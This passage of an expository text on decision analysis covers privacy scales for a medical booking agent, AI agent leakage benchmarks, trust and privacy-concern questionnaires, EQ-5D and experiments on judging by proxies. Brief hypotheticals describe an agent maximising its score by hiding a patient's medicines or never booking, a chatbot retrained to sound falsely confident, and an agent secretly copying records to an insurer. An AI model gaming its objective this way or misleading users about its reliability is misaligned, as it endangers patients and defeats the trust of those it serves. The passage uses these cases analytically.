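For "send the minimum", the expected utility of privacy is 0.85 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.9725, and the score is 0.8 × 0.9725 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.878. Each day of waiting lowers the score by 0.01, so this policy's lead is equivalent to only about two days of waiting. If clinics took 13 days instead of 10 to give her an appointment under this policy, "fill in the form" would come first.

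The forecasts cover a year because small risks add up. An agent with a 1 per cent chance of reaching level 4 in each booking has an almost 10 per cent chance of reaching it at least once in ten bookings. Staab and colleagues saw this in sequences of about six tasks. Across six models, agents handled 68.1 to 89.5 per cent of single steps without a privacy failure, but only 13.0 to 52.9 per cent of whole sequences. Guo and colleagues found that repeating each task five times raised the share of tasks with a leak by 4 to 19 percentage points.

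### Searching for options that she would reject

Before anyone relies on the scores, the analyst asks what an agent would do if it cared about nothing else. He can invent such options himself, ask colleagues to compete at it, or have a program propose policies and read the ones with the highest scores. Three turn up quickly:

- The agent hides her medicines from the surgeon, although some antidepressants raise the risk of bleeding. Privacy is at level 0 and the wait is 4 days, so the score is 0.96.
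- The agent never books anything. Nobody learns a sensitive detail, and if the analyst enters the wait as 20 days, the score is 0.80, which is better than "send everything".
- The agent asks her about every field on every form. At level 0 and with a wait of 6 days, it scores 0.94, but she delegated the booking to avoid this work.

She would reject all three, and each shows something the scores leave out. As Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model would predict, an agent that maximises the score has no reason to preserve safe care or her free time.

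She will not trade safe care for privacy here, so the analyst makes it a condition that the agent must obtain an appointment within 20 days and tell the clinic about her medicines and allergies. The three policies in the table already meet this condition. She will trade some of her own effort for privacy. Staab and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their system, which completes more authorised tasks when it may consult the user but hands some of the work back to the user. If she would wait one extra day to avoid a question, and "send the minimum" involves one question per booking, its score falls to 0.868, which is still the highest, but it would lose that lead with three questions per booking.

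No such search will find every perverse option, because some will appear only once the agent is in use. The analyst should therefore log what the agent does and repeat the search when the agent's abilities or the clinics' forms change.

### Revising the measures at Woodward-Clyde

In 1972 a planning committee at Woodward-Clyde listed twelve attributes for judging the firm's long-range plans. Keeney and Keshavan Nair, a vice-president of one of the firm's companies, later asked of each, "Can a better attribute be found?" They decided that one could in several cases.

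They began with the firm's ability to attract investment from its shareholders, measured by the number of shares requested divided by the firm's fees. Readers had to remember what a share was worth to interpret that figure, so the measure was changed to use the dollar value of the shares. The committee later dropped the attribute because retained earnings and pay already covered it. Two attributes for the retirement plan served the same objective and were combined, which left ten attributes.

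The committee had measured the firm's foreign work by the share of places abroad with suitable work that the firm covered adequately. But the main reasons for expanding abroad were to soften the effect of an American recession and to take current opportunities. The committee therefore switched to foreign business as a percentage of American business, which was easier to count and a more direct measure of the firm's exposure to a recession.

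One replacement is harder to defend. The firm wanted its staff to have more relevant experience, and the old measure compared the years of experience it had with the years it needed. Because the priority at the time was to increase experience, the committee replaced this measure with the percentage of fees spent on giving staff experience. Spending is easy to count, but it is only a means to experience, so the new measure is more of a proxy than the old one. The committee also had to change the measure of professional development, which had included the same spending.

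The measure of formal training was the average number of degrees per professional, with a bachelor's degree counted as one, a master's as two and a doctorate as three. In 1972 the committee set the best value at 2.25 rather than 3, which would have meant that everyone had a doctorate. Nair and Keeney then worked out that, to reach 2.25 with a quarter of the staff holding only a bachelor's degree, at least half would need doctorates. They made a table of the mixes of degrees that would produce each average, and Nair used it to lower the best value to 2.1. They also narrowed the range from 1–3 to 1.5–2.5, because the firm could not have existed in anything like its present form outside those limits.

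Different mixes of degrees can still have the same average. A firm in which everyone has a master's degree scores 2, and so does one split evenly between bachelor's degrees and doctorates. To address this, Keeney had people choose the best mix for each average and then compare those mixes. This makes the values consistent, but they are correct only if the firm would have the best mix for its average.

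The time frame also affected the weights. Nair gave retained earnings a weight of 0.75 when the attributes described a single year and 0.67 when they described three-year averages, because the firm could use its savings to recover from one bad year on the other attributes, but not from several. The analyst should record the same kind of reasoning for the patient's scale, with the old wording, the new wording, who asked for the change and why. Someone who later wonders why a guess counts as much as being told can then look up the calendar cases instead of starting again.

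### Records, epsilon, leakage rates and official severity levels

A constructed scale is unnecessary if an existing number works as well. The easiest candidate is the number of records the agent discloses. The patient wants the clinic to have some records and not others, so the best number is somewhere in the middle, as in Woodward-Clyde's preferences over degrees. The count also rises by the same amount whether the agent discloses her shoe size or her diagnosis, regardless of who receives it, and stays at zero when the agent reveals her condition by clicking on a link for people with depression.

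Epsilon, written ε, comes from differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee for results computed from many people's data. A randomised procedure M satisfies it if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record and any set S of possible results,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S).

The smaller ε is, the less the published result can depend on any one person. With ε = 1, the result can change the odds by a factor of at most 2.72. If an insurer knew everyone else's records and thought there was a 10 per cent chance that she has depression, seeing the result could raise that estimate to at most 23 per cent. No leakage test offers such a guarantee. The guarantee would be useful if the clinic later published statistics about its patients, but the method does not suit the booking itself, because the clinic has to know exactly who is coming and why, and random noise in her list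 of medicines would be dangerous. ε also takes no account of who receives the information, whether her surgeon or her manager.

Leakage rates from tests of AI agents come closer to measuring privacy. *AgentDAM* (2025) measures how well web agents perform their tasks and whether they leak private information that the task doesn't require. *CI-Work* (2026) tests office tasks and reports separate rates for leaks, violations and needed information conveyed. Agents that conveyed more of the needed information also tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.40. Staab and colleagues attach to every sensitive fact a list of the people who may know it, so their benchmark takes the recipient into account. In a pilot with 240 steps, they found 87 privacy failures. A measure of completed tasks would have missed 67 of them, because the agent had done what the user asked in those steps.

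A leakage rate does not measure how bad each leak is. Suppose two agents each leak something in 10 per cent of periods. The first always tells a receptionist too much (level 1), so its expected privacy utility is 0.99. The second always tells the manager (level 4), so its expected privacy utility is 0.90. The difference is worth about seven days of waiting. An overall rate can also hide large differences between kinds of information. In Guo and colleagues' tests of 12 agents, booking details leaked at an average rate of 76.5 per cent and credit-card information at 17.1 per cent. The agents' overall rates, from 32.5 to 94.4 per cent of tasks, are also poor forecasts of ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the instructions to make leaks more likely. The analyst can still use such tests if the records show who received what and the tasks resemble real bookings. Raters can then assign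 each result to a level, and the frequencies help the analyst forecast how likely a policy is to lead to each level.

Official guidance on privacy impact assessments already contains described levels. The French data protection authority, CNIL, distinguishes four degrees of severity, from negligible to maximum, mainly by how hard people would find it to overcome the consequences. These levels cover what happens after a disclosure, including irreversible harm, while the patient's scale leaves her to imagine all this. But they have to suit every organisation and every kind of data, so their wording is general, and two raters could easily disagree about whether colleagues knowing about the patient's depression would cause "significant inconveniences" or "significant consequences". The levels are also only ranked, and CNIL has organisations plot severity against likelihood on a map, which has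 the weaknesses of any risk matrix. An analyst could use the official levels to check that he has not overlooked a serious harm, and his own scale to choose the policy.

### Whether the patient has such preferences at all

The numbers 0.25 and 0.8 came from questions the patient had never considered. Many psychologists think that people construct their preferences while answering such questions, rather than reporting ones they already had, and that a different question therefore produces a different preference.

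Gregory and colleagues review studies of how people value things in money. In one set of studies, people stated a higher willingness to pay for a better camera or video recorder than for cleaner air, but preferred the cleaner air when they had to choose. Residents of Toronto would pay almost as much to preserve fishing in the lakes of one small area of Ontario as in all the province's lakes. In a 1979 study, people judged the seriousness of a death from a given cause as a multiple of a standard loss to society, which was 1 million dollars for one group and 10,000 dollars for another. An alcohol-related death averaged 0.91 times the standard in the first group and 0.89 times in the second, which implies values of about 910,000 dollars and 8,900 dollars. Over 34 causes of death, the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94, so people had stable views on which deaths were worse but apparently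 had no sum of money in mind.

The patient may be in the same position. She may be sure that she would rather a stranger knew than a colleague, but have no idea how many days of waiting that preference is worth.

Gregory and colleagues accept the evidence. They argue that if people build their values while answering, the analyst should help them build carefully, like an architect, instead of digging for values like an archaeologist. Since there is no true value to compare the answer with, the analyst has to defend the process. They say the analyst should deal with each dimension of value separately, give people little reason to refuse to answer, exclude irrelevant considerations, leave the facts to experts, ask the question that the decision actually raises, and check that the answers are consistent with one another.

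Research on judgement has found that people who face a complex option tend to simplify it, and use fewer of its features than they say they do. The patient would probably do the same if the analyst just asked which policy she liked best. These findings are evidence against the view of many economists, who trusted people's judgements of a whole more than their judgements of its parts.

But two competent analysts could ask consistent, well-explained questions and end up with different utilities. The analyst can check which differences would change the choice. Suppose the person answering valued level 3 at 0.35 instead of 0.25 when asked another way, but still said that level 4 with no wait was as good as level 3 with a 20-day wait. The weight on waiting would rise, and "fill in the form" would narrowly overtake "send the minimum". "Send everything" would not come first as long as she valued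 level 3 no higher than level 2.

The analyst can also let the patient answer with a range. In *Robust decision analysis under severe uncertainty and ambiguous tradeoffs*, the expert named one gamble that was clearly worse than a given outcome and one that was clearly better, instead of having to find the exact gamble that was as good. He also compared outcomes close to a realistic state of affairs, instead of imagining everything at its worst. The analysis ruled out three of the six plans for the crayfish, though it could not identify a single best one. If the patient says only that level 3 is worth between 0.2 and 0.4, the analyst can rule out "send everything" and tell her that the choice between the other two depends on how much she minds waiting.

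## Surveys that measure trust, privacy concern, reputation and health

The levels of the patient's privacy scale describe what could happen to her information. Researchers who study trust, privacy concern or reputation usually use questionnaires instead. They ask people how strongly they agree with a set of statements and use the answers to score each person's attitude. An analyst looking for an existing measure of trust will probably find a questionnaire first, but it suits the decision only if the decision maker cares about the attitude itself.

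### How researchers build a questionnaire scale

Researchers start with a pool of items drawn from theory, interviews and older questionnaires, and give them to a few hundred people. If several items reflect the same attitude, the answers to them should rise and fall together. Researchers then use factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that would explain the correlations between the answers. An item's loading measures how strongly it depends on a factor. If two items depend on a single factor, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7, their answers should correlate at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

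In an exploratory analysis, researchers derive the factors from the data. For a confirmatory analysis, they specify in advance which items belong to which factor, then measure how far the observed correlations depart from the predicted ones, preferably in a new group of people. A common measure of this misfit is the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which many researchers want to be below 0.06.

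In *Trusting Your AI Agent Emotionally and Cognitively* (2024), exploratory analysis reduced 33 items on trust in an AI agent to 27. Eighteen of those formed a factor for cognitive trust, and the other nine formed a factor for affective trust.

Reliability is the consistency of the scores. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which for k standardised items with an average correlation of r is

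α = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

The two factors had alphas of 0.98 and 0.96. A high alpha does not show that the items measure one thing. Suppose a questionnaire has 12 items in two groups of six, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and none between the groups. The average correlation is 0.27 and alpha is 0.82, which most researchers would call good, although the total score mixes two unrelated attitudes.

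Researchers therefore also check convergent validity, meaning that items for the same attitude correlate strongly, and discriminant validity, meaning that items for different attitudes do not. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports such a check on an 11-item scale of trust in AI by Choung and colleagues. The scale is meant to cover benevolence, integrity and competence, but respondents hardly distinguished benevolence from integrity when rating an AI company's product. The two factors correlated at 0.966, more strongly than either was related to its own items, so the researchers merged them.

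A scale can also work differently in different groups. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) tested a new trust scale across nationalities and found that some items had different baselines, so equally trusting people from different countries would answer them differently. A raw difference between two countries' averages on those items may therefore not reflect a difference in trust.

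### The Jian scale of trust in automation

The questionnaire that researchers most often use to measure trust in AI comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), which derived its items from data rather than from a theory of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each of 138 words related to trust and added words of their own. Another 120 students rated how closely each of 96 words related to trust or distrust. Thirty more people then compared 30 of the words in pairs, and a cluster analysis grouped the words they found similar. Jian and colleagues turned these groups into 12 statements. For example, "deception", "lie", "falsity" and four other words became "The system is deceptive."

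No one rated an actual machine at any stage. An expert review in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) calls the method of generating items non-standard and says it is unclear whether anyone tested the final statements.

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because the words' average ratings for the two correlated at about −0.95. This correlation is across words rather than people, so it shows only that words close to trust in meaning are far from distrust. A user could still trust a chatbot to write poems and distrust its scientific references.

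*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) tested the scale on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched a video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, and one of the two systems worked well while the other failed. The failing chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. Average trust on the seven-point scale was clearly higher when the system worked, at 4.57 versus 2.00 for the chatbot and 4.10 versus 2.06 for the vehicle.

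Across people, trust and distrust correlated at only −0.70. A single-factor model fitted badly (RMSEA 0.157). Separate factors for the seven trust items and the five distrust items lowered the RMSEA to 0.103, still above the researchers' own cut-off of 0.06. The researchers recommend scoring trust and distrust separately and strongly advise against combining them into a total.

McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, also found two factors but kept the total score. They had 270 people in each of two studies read descriptions of AI applications that performed well or badly, or behaved fairly or unfairly. The total score changed with both performance and fairness. The total score, people's background, their general readiness to trust and the version they had read together explained over 70 per cent of the variation in their intention to use the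 system. McGrath and colleagues justify the total partly by its high internal consistency (an alpha of 0.94), but this is weak support, as the 12-item example shows.

Both teams concede that the second factor may come from the wording, because all the distrust items are negative and people sometimes misread negative statements. Reporting two scores is still safer, since anyone who wants a combined score can calculate it. A combined score also hides the useful distinction between someone who has good reasons both to trust and to distrust a system and someone who knows nothing about it. The first person might answer 6 to every item, and the second might answer 2. After the analyst reverses the distrust items, their combined scores are 4.3 and 3.7, both near the middle of the scale.

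Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. The skew matters less when a researcher uses the scale to compare two systems than when a company cites an average above 4 as evidence that users trust its product.

Researchers continue to develop new questionnaires. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) introduces one for people who turn to language models for emotional support. It covers seven constructs, including perceived bias, which is measured with a new scale. Such a questionnaire fits its setting better than the Jian scale's 12 statements about automation, but its scores cannot be compared directly with that scale's two decades of results.

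### The IUIPC scale of privacy concern

Malhotra and colleagues developed the Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns scale, or IUIPC, from an older questionnaire about organisations. Respondents rate their agreement, on a seven-point scale, with ten statements about control over personal information, awareness of how companies use it, and how it is collected. Students in a marketing class interviewed households near their university. The researchers explored the factors with 293 people and confirmed them with another 449, and the model fit the data well.

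In *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concern (IUIPC)*, Groß (2020) repeated the test with three British samples of 205, 379 and 433 people. He confirmed that three factors describe the answers better than one or two, but the overall fit was poor, with an RMSEA of 0.10 in the main sample. This was largely due to two items for which the factors explained only 17 and 20 per cent of the variation in answers, while Groß required at least half. Morton had already dropped the same two items after a study of 353 people.

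The scale fits the data better without those items. *Towards Valid and Reliable Privacy Concern Scales* (2023) uses the resulting eight-item form as its main example. However, this form has only two items each for control and awareness, which Groß acknowledges is fewer than researchers normally want.

Random error in a score weakens its correlation with any other variable, multiplying it by the square root of the score's reliability. If privacy concern and behaviour truly correlate at 0.5, a concern score with a reliability of 0.65 will show a correlation of about 0.40, even when behaviour is measured perfectly. Researchers have long puzzled over a "privacy paradox", in which people say they care about privacy and then give their data away. Groß points out that measurement error could explain some of this gap.

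The wording also raises doubts because the questionnaire contains the word "privacy" four times, has no reversed items, and includes statements that hardly anyone would reject, such as one that companies should disclose how they use data. In Groß's main sample, the average for awareness was 6.51 out of 7. When nearly everyone agrees, researchers cannot use the answers to distinguish worried people from indifferent ones. Different questionnaires also may not measure the same concern. Groß reports that the total IUIPC score correlated at only 0.246 with a privacy-concern scale by Buchanan and colleagues.

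### Trust is not trustworthiness, and concern is not loss

Scharowski and colleagues distinguish three things that people often confuse. Actual trustworthiness is a property of the system, perceived trustworthiness is a person's assessment of that property, and trust is the attitude that follows. Their experiment shows how much these can differ. They used staged videos and lowered average trust by two points or more by changing what people saw. McGrath and colleagues changed trust with written descriptions alone.

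A company could do the same in the other direction. Suppose its medical chatbot gives a wrong dose in 2 per cent of answers and expresses uncertainty in 20 per cent. The company retrains it to sound confident every time, and wrong doses rise to 4 per cent. Most users cannot check a dose, so they notice only the added confidence, and their trust scores may well rise even though the error rate has doubled. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* found that trust scores rise with frequency of use (a correlation of 0.44) and with self-reported tendencies towards addiction (0.38). These correlations don't show which causes which, but frequent use and addictive tendencies are characteristics of users, and both can be high even when the system is poor.

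Privacy concern has the same problem. Malhotra and colleagues define it as a person's subjective view of how fairly information is handled. If the patient's booking agent stopped showing her what it sends to clinics and began copying her records to an insurer, she might worry less, even though the outcome moved from level 0 to level 4 on her scale. An agent that sent less but reported every disclosure could worry her more. The IUIPC might miss both changes in her worry because its statements, which use words such as "usually", are meant to measure a lasting trait, according to Groß.

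A safety team wants trust that matches trustworthiness, which researchers call calibrated trust. To assess it, the team needs to compare the survey results with a separate measure of the system, such as its error rate. Distrust of a bad system then counts as a success. Attitudes can also be fundamental objectives. A patient who lies awake worrying about her privacy is worse off even if none of her data has leaked, and an analyst can count that harm by making worry a separate attribute.

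### A reputation index and the financial halo

A survey can measure a company's reputation directly if it asks people who know the industry. *Fortune* bases its rankings on ratings by several thousand executives, directors and financial analysts, who each rate companies in their own industry. In the version that critics have studied most, respondents scored each company from 0 to 10 on eight attributes, including quality of management, quality of products, innovation, financial soundness, and responsibility to the community and the environment. A company's overall score is the average of these scores.

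Fryxell and Wang (1994) examined the factors behind these ratings and concluded that the index mainly measures a company's reputation as an investment. Brown and Perry (1994) described a financial "halo", in which raters who know that a company is profitable also rate it highly on other attributes. The halo makes the index look reliable. If the eight attributes correlate at 0.8 on average, alpha is 0.97, but the correlations may arise because knowing about a company's profits affects raters' answers on every attribute.

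Brown and Perry proposed removing the halo statistically, by predicting each rating from past financial results and keeping only the part that the results do not explain. This is reasonable for a researcher who wants to know whether reputation leads to profit. However, it can also remove deserved admiration, because good management causes both admiration and profits. Even without the halo, the index would still be only a proxy for what matters to the manager with the new product, who cares about customers and retailers.

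### Rossiter's case for content validity

Rossiter (2002), in *The C-OAR-SE procedure for scale development in marketing*, argues that researchers rely far too much on statistics of this kind. He holds that a construct is complete only when it specifies an object, an attribute and the people who judge, so the quality of IBM's service as its managers see it is a different construct from its quality as customers see it. He considers content validity the only essential kind of validity. This is an argument, made before anyone collects data, that the items properly represent the construct. In his procedure, experts settle it after open-ended interviews with the kind of people who will answer the items. He also argues that no further empirical test can show that one scale is more valid than another, because the usual tests assume the theory behind the usual scales.

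Rossiter's strongest example is social class, which he treats as the sum of occupational prestige, education, income and the standing of one's neighbourhood. These components make up social class whether or not they correlate. If a researcher dropped income because it correlated weakly with the rest, the scale would be more consistent but would no longer measure social class. Rossiter complains that marketing researchers do this routinely, deleting necessary items to get a single factor and adding unnecessary ones to raise alpha. He accepts statistical tests for an attribute such as innovativeness, where the items are only a sample of outward signs, and asks for an alpha of about 0.8 in those cases.

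The short trust scale of McGrath and colleagues illustrates his complaint. They kept the three items that did best on statistical criteria, which cover confidence in the assistant, its reliability and being able to trust it, and dropped the items on integrity. In a further study with 180 people, scores on the short form still differed between a fair and an unfair assistant, but only integrity varied in that study. If an update made the assistant more accurate and less honest, the three answers could not show which change had moved the score. One of the selection criteria was an item's correlation with the intention to use the system, and Rossiter warns that maximising prediction usually makes a measure less valid.

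In Samuel Messick's formulation of the standard psychometric view, validity is an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory together support the conclusions people draw from scores. On this view, evidence about content is necessary but not enough, because experts can agree on an item that respondents read differently. The IUIPC seems to be an example, since two of its items failed even though Groß calls its argument for relevance compelling.

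He had also criticised those two items on reading them, because each asks about two things at once, such as being "aware" and being "knowledgeable". A careful reader could have caught them without any data. But he also found loaded words and leading statements in other items that passed the statistical tests, so the data were needed to show which of the criticised items damaged the factors.

Most constructed attributes in decision analysis resemble social class more than innovativeness. The analyst should therefore first justify what the scale includes, and should not delete a component because it fails to correlate with the others. Data can also be used to check, for example, whether raters agree on the levels.

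### EQ-5D: a survey joined to a decision scale

EQ-5D is a health questionnaire maintained by the EuroQol Group, an international network of researchers. It covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, respondents rate each one on five levels, from no problems to extreme problems or inability. The five answers form a five-digit code for the person's health state. For example, state 21341 means slight problems in walking, none in self-care, moderate problems in usual activities, severe pain and no anxiety. There are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible states.

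So far this is a survey, although it asks about a person's condition rather than an attitude. It becomes a decision scale when members of the public value the states. Interviewers get these values with the time trade-off, by asking a person to imagine ten years in a given state and then say what shorter time in full health would be equally good. If the answer is seven years, the state is worth 7/10 = 0.7. Full health is worth 1 and being dead is worth 0.

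Some health states seem worse than being dead. For these, the interviewer adds ten years of full health before the ten years in the state, and again finds how many years of full health alone would be equally good. A respondent who answers six years thinks the ten years in the state cancel out four years of full health, so the state is worth (6 − 10)/10 = −0.4. Respondents also choose between pairs of states, with no mention of time, which shows how they weigh one dimension of health against another.

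Because nobody could value 3,125 states in an interview, researchers following the EuroQol protocol obtain time trade-offs for 86 states, ten per person, and estimate the rest with a statistical model. Devlin, Shah and colleagues interviewed 996 people for *Valuing health-related quality of life* (2018), the value set for England. In their model, each problem subtracts a fixed amount from 1. For state 21341, the deductions are 0.058 for walking, 0.063 for usual activities and 0.276 for pain, which leaves 0.603. If an operation leaves the patient with only slight pain, the value rises to 0.937. Over ten years, the gain of 0.334 amounts to 3.34 quality-adjusted life years, the unit in which many health systems compare treatments.

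The steps between levels are far from equal. In the English set, moving from slight to moderate pain lowers the score by 0.021, while moving from moderate to severe pain lowers it by 0.192. NICE, which advises the health service in England on treatments, declined to recommend this set after reviewers questioned the quality of the interview data.

Values also differ by country. Versteegh and colleagues published values for the Netherlands in 2016, Shiroiwa and colleagues published values for Japan the same year, and Pickard and colleagues published values for the United States in 2019.

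| Health state | England | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to walk about, no other problem | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Extremely anxious or depressed, no other problem | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Worst level on all five dimensions | −0.29 | −0.57 | −0.45 | −0.03 |

If a health service could cure only one of the first two conditions, curing the anxious patient would produce the larger gain under the Dutch values (0.47 against 0.25), while curing the patient who cannot walk would produce the larger gain under the Japanese values (0.30 against 0.26). Such differences may come partly from method, since the English researchers combined both kinds of question in their model and the Dutch relied on time trade-offs, but they probably also reflect real differences in what people fear. In either case, an analyst who uses another country's values also adopts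 that country's priorities.

EQ-5D separates describing a health state from valuing it, as the smelter analysis did with illness. Patients report their own state and the public values it, so people who have never had a condition decide how bad it is. Patients who have lived with an illness for years often rate it as less bad than the public does.

The descriptions are less detailed than those of a good constructed attribute. "Moderate" pain is not defined further, so two patients with the same injury may tick different boxes. The questionnaire covers only the day it is filled in, so it may miss a patient's weekly migraines. The time trade-off also assumes that a year in a health state is worth the same whether the state lasts one year or ten.

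Five dimensions cannot cover all of health. Sight, hearing, sleep, tiredness and memory count only if they affect one of the five. A hearing aid may help someone follow conversations without changing any of her answers, and its measured benefit would then be zero. Researchers have tested additional dimensions for such cases. A sixth dimension with five levels would raise the number of states to 15,625, and the public would have to value the new scale before anyone could use it to compare treatments.

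## Experiments on people who judge by proxies

The people who value health states for EQ-5D read a description of the state itself. Many decision makers instead have to value a proxy for what they care about, such as a year's emissions or a customer survey score. Psychologists and accounting researchers have run experiments to see what errors people make when they judge by proxies.

### The pollution experiment

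Fischer and colleagues had each subject make two sets of utility assessments about pollution control. Each outcome combined a cost with an amount of pollution-related illness in the first set, and with a level of emissions, the proxy for illness, in the second. Given the link between emissions and illness, a subject's first set of answers determines how much weight she should give emissions in the second. Each subject was therefore judged against her own answers, so caring a great deal about health did not in itself count as bias.

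Nearly every subject gave emissions more weight than their answers about illness justified. The bias was large, and it substantially reduced expected utility in a simulated policy decision.

The size of such a loss depends on the options. In the smelter example, a councillor who shifts all the weight on illness to emissions would pay 150 million dollars for a cut worth 60 million. Her mistake wastes only 5 million if the tight controls cost 65 million more than the loose ones, but 40 million, or 0.16 on the council's utility scale, if they cost 100 million more.

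Fischer and colleagues developed three models of what people might be doing instead of the proper calculation. As its name suggests, the best guess model has people replace the range of possible illness with the outcome they think most likely. In the worst case model they assume the worst outcome. In the relative importance model they set the weights from a general attitude about how much health matters compared with money, without working out how much of one they would give up for the other. Applied to the smelter, the models give very different values for the full cut in emissions:

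| Model | Illness assumed at lowest emissions | Illness assumed at highest emissions | Value of the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | All three levels, by probability | All three levels, by probability | $60 million |
| Best guess | Few cases | A moderate number | $75 million |
| Worst case | Many cases | Many cases | $0 |
| Relative importance | None in particular | None in particular | $150 million |

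The first two heuristics can err in either direction, depending on how the proxy is linked to the objective. If a moderate number of cases were the most likely outcome at both emissions levels, a councillor who relied on her best guess would see no benefit in the cut. If she guessed the average number of cases and minded each case equally, she would give emissions the right weight. A councillor who goes by relative importance always gives an imperfect proxy too much weight, and she gives it the same weight even after the epidemiologists revise their forecasts. The experiment's results strongly favoured this third model, which fits the finding that almost everyone was biased in the same direction.

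This is one experiment on one proxy, and the direction of the effect probably carries over to other proxies better than its size. If people transfer the objective's weight to the proxy, the error is small when the proxy predicts the objective well and large when it does not, so the size found for one proxy is a poor guide to the size for another. Emissions may also be an unusual case. A subject who thought of haze or dying trees when she read the word had a good reason to give emissions extra weight, but the comparison with illness alone would count that extra weight as bias. A proxy such as months of processing has fewer associations of this kind.

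*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) tested whether people's general attitudes predict how they judge particular responses. Participants rated how important attributes such as helpfulness were to them in an AI system's responses. The researchers estimated how much weight people's judgements of responses gave to seven measurable features of the text, each a proxy for one attribute. Relevance to the prompt, for example, was the proxy for helpfulness. On average, people who rated an attribute as more important gave its proxy only slightly more weight, and the relationship was statistically indistinguishable from zero (0.09, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.08 to 0.25). It was clearest for helpfulness, but after correction for the number of tests, even that result held for only one of the two ways of measuring importance.

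The two findings are compatible. Subjects in the pollution experiment assessed a proxy they could see, whereas in this one the researchers inferred the weights from judgements of responses. Participants who care about helpfulness may also mean something by it that relevance to the prompt does not measure. Either way, an analyst who asks "how important is this to you?" learns little that is usable as a weight.

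### Expressing values that are already known

The subjects in the pollution study had to work out what emissions implied and then express a preference. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002), in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, isolated the second step by having people act for someone whose values they knew. Eighty MBA students imagined working for a company that sells ski holidays. Bar graphs, which stayed in view, showed how much the company valued each feature of a trip. In one version, price accounted for 36 per cent of the total, the quality of the slopes for 28, the chance of excellent snow for 16, travel time for 11 and night life for 9. Any consistent departure from these weights was therefore an error. The students received 10 dollars, plus about 5 more depending on their accuracy.

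The students first practised on trips that differed in two features. In one exercise, they had to find the price that would make a trip with a 90 per cent chance of excellent snow as good as a 300-dollar trip with a 50 per cent chance. The better snow was worth 16 points and the full 600-dollar price range was worth 36, so the snow was worth about 16/36 × 600 = 267 dollars and the answer was 300 + 267, or roughly 570 dollars. The bars had no numbers, so the students had to judge the lengths by eye.

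Each student then made 18 judgements of each of three kinds, all involving five features. In the rating task, the student scored a single trip from 1 to 9. In the choice task, the student picked the best of three trips. In the matching task, the student gave the level of the most important feature (price, in the version above) that would make two trips equally good. A second study repeated the experiment with 60 MBA students and more complicated values.

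| Error compared with the company's values | Choice | Rating | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the most important feature, first study | −7% | −9% | +46% |
| The same, second study | −9% | −21% | +23% |
| Share of a feature's value in the step from worst to middle level, first study | +39% | +18% | +6% |
| The same, second study | +30% | +21% | −5% |

Matching gave too much weight to the feature in which the students gave their answers. If a weight of 36 rises by 46 per cent, to about 53, and the other weights shrink in proportion, the better snow appears worth only about 135 dollars, half its true value. With the second study's error of 23 per cent, it would appear worth about 190 dollars. Huber and colleagues think that people start from the price in front of them and adjust it too little. They conclude that employees who put a dollar value on a new health benefit will probably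 undervalue it.

The analyst in the launch decision asked the manager how much profit she would give up for better reviews. This is matching in dollars, so her answer may well undervalue reputation. If he asks her to price a proxy such as complaints, she may overvalue it for the reason found in the pollution experiment, but answering in dollars may also lead her to undervalue it. He has no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

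The students' matching answers closely preserved the ratios between the other features. So if the manager prices both better reviews and shorter delays in dollars, the analyst can trust the ratio between the two amounts more than either amount. The analyst could also ask the reverse question, what improvement in reputation would make up for a given loss of profit, and check whether the answers agree. However, Huber and colleagues always used the most important feature for matching, so they could not show how large the bias would be with a minor one.

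Choice and rating both distorted the spacing of levels within a feature. In the first study, the company valued the middle level exactly halfway between the worst and the best. The students' choices implied that it was worth about 70 per cent of the range, and their ratings implied about 59 per cent. People seem to use the middle level as a reference point and treat anything below it as a loss. When choosing, they may also reject any trip that has the worst level of some feature before they look at its advantages.

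The students' caution was a mistake, because the company's values were on the screen and the students earned more by following them. When people judge for themselves, an observer often cannot tell whether such caution is a mistake, since a loss may really hurt more than an equal gain pleases. Because of this caution, an analyst who infers the utilities of a constructed scale from people's choices is likely to exaggerate the step up from the bottom level.

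The second study tested whether matching had done well on spacing only because the first study's steps were equal. For some features the company now cared most about avoiding the worst level, and for others about reaching the best. Matching still followed the company's values closely. Ratings were almost the same under both patterns, so an analyst could not use them to work out which steps on a scale are large.

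In both studies, choice and rating also produced weights for the three most important features that were too close together. A true difference of 10 points between two weights appeared as about 7 points in the first study and 6 in the second. The researchers had expected the opposite for choice, because in earlier experiments people choosing for themselves leaned towards the option that was better on the most prominent attribute. Most of those experiments used two attributes and no displayed values.

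The students trusted the tasks in a different order. Their confidence in the first study, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged 63 for choice and 43 for matching, and they found choice the easiest and most realistic. Matching took 26 seconds per judgement, choice 19 and rating 11. A decision maker's comfort with a question is therefore weak evidence that her answer reflects her values.

The participants in the experiment also performed close to their best, because they had training, a reward for accuracy and a picture of the right values. The patient who values levels of privacy has no such picture. The training may still be worth copying. Huber and colleagues found their agents more consistent than people usually are when they judge by their own values, and ask whether displaying a person's own values as bars would help her choose.

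### How differently people read the same label

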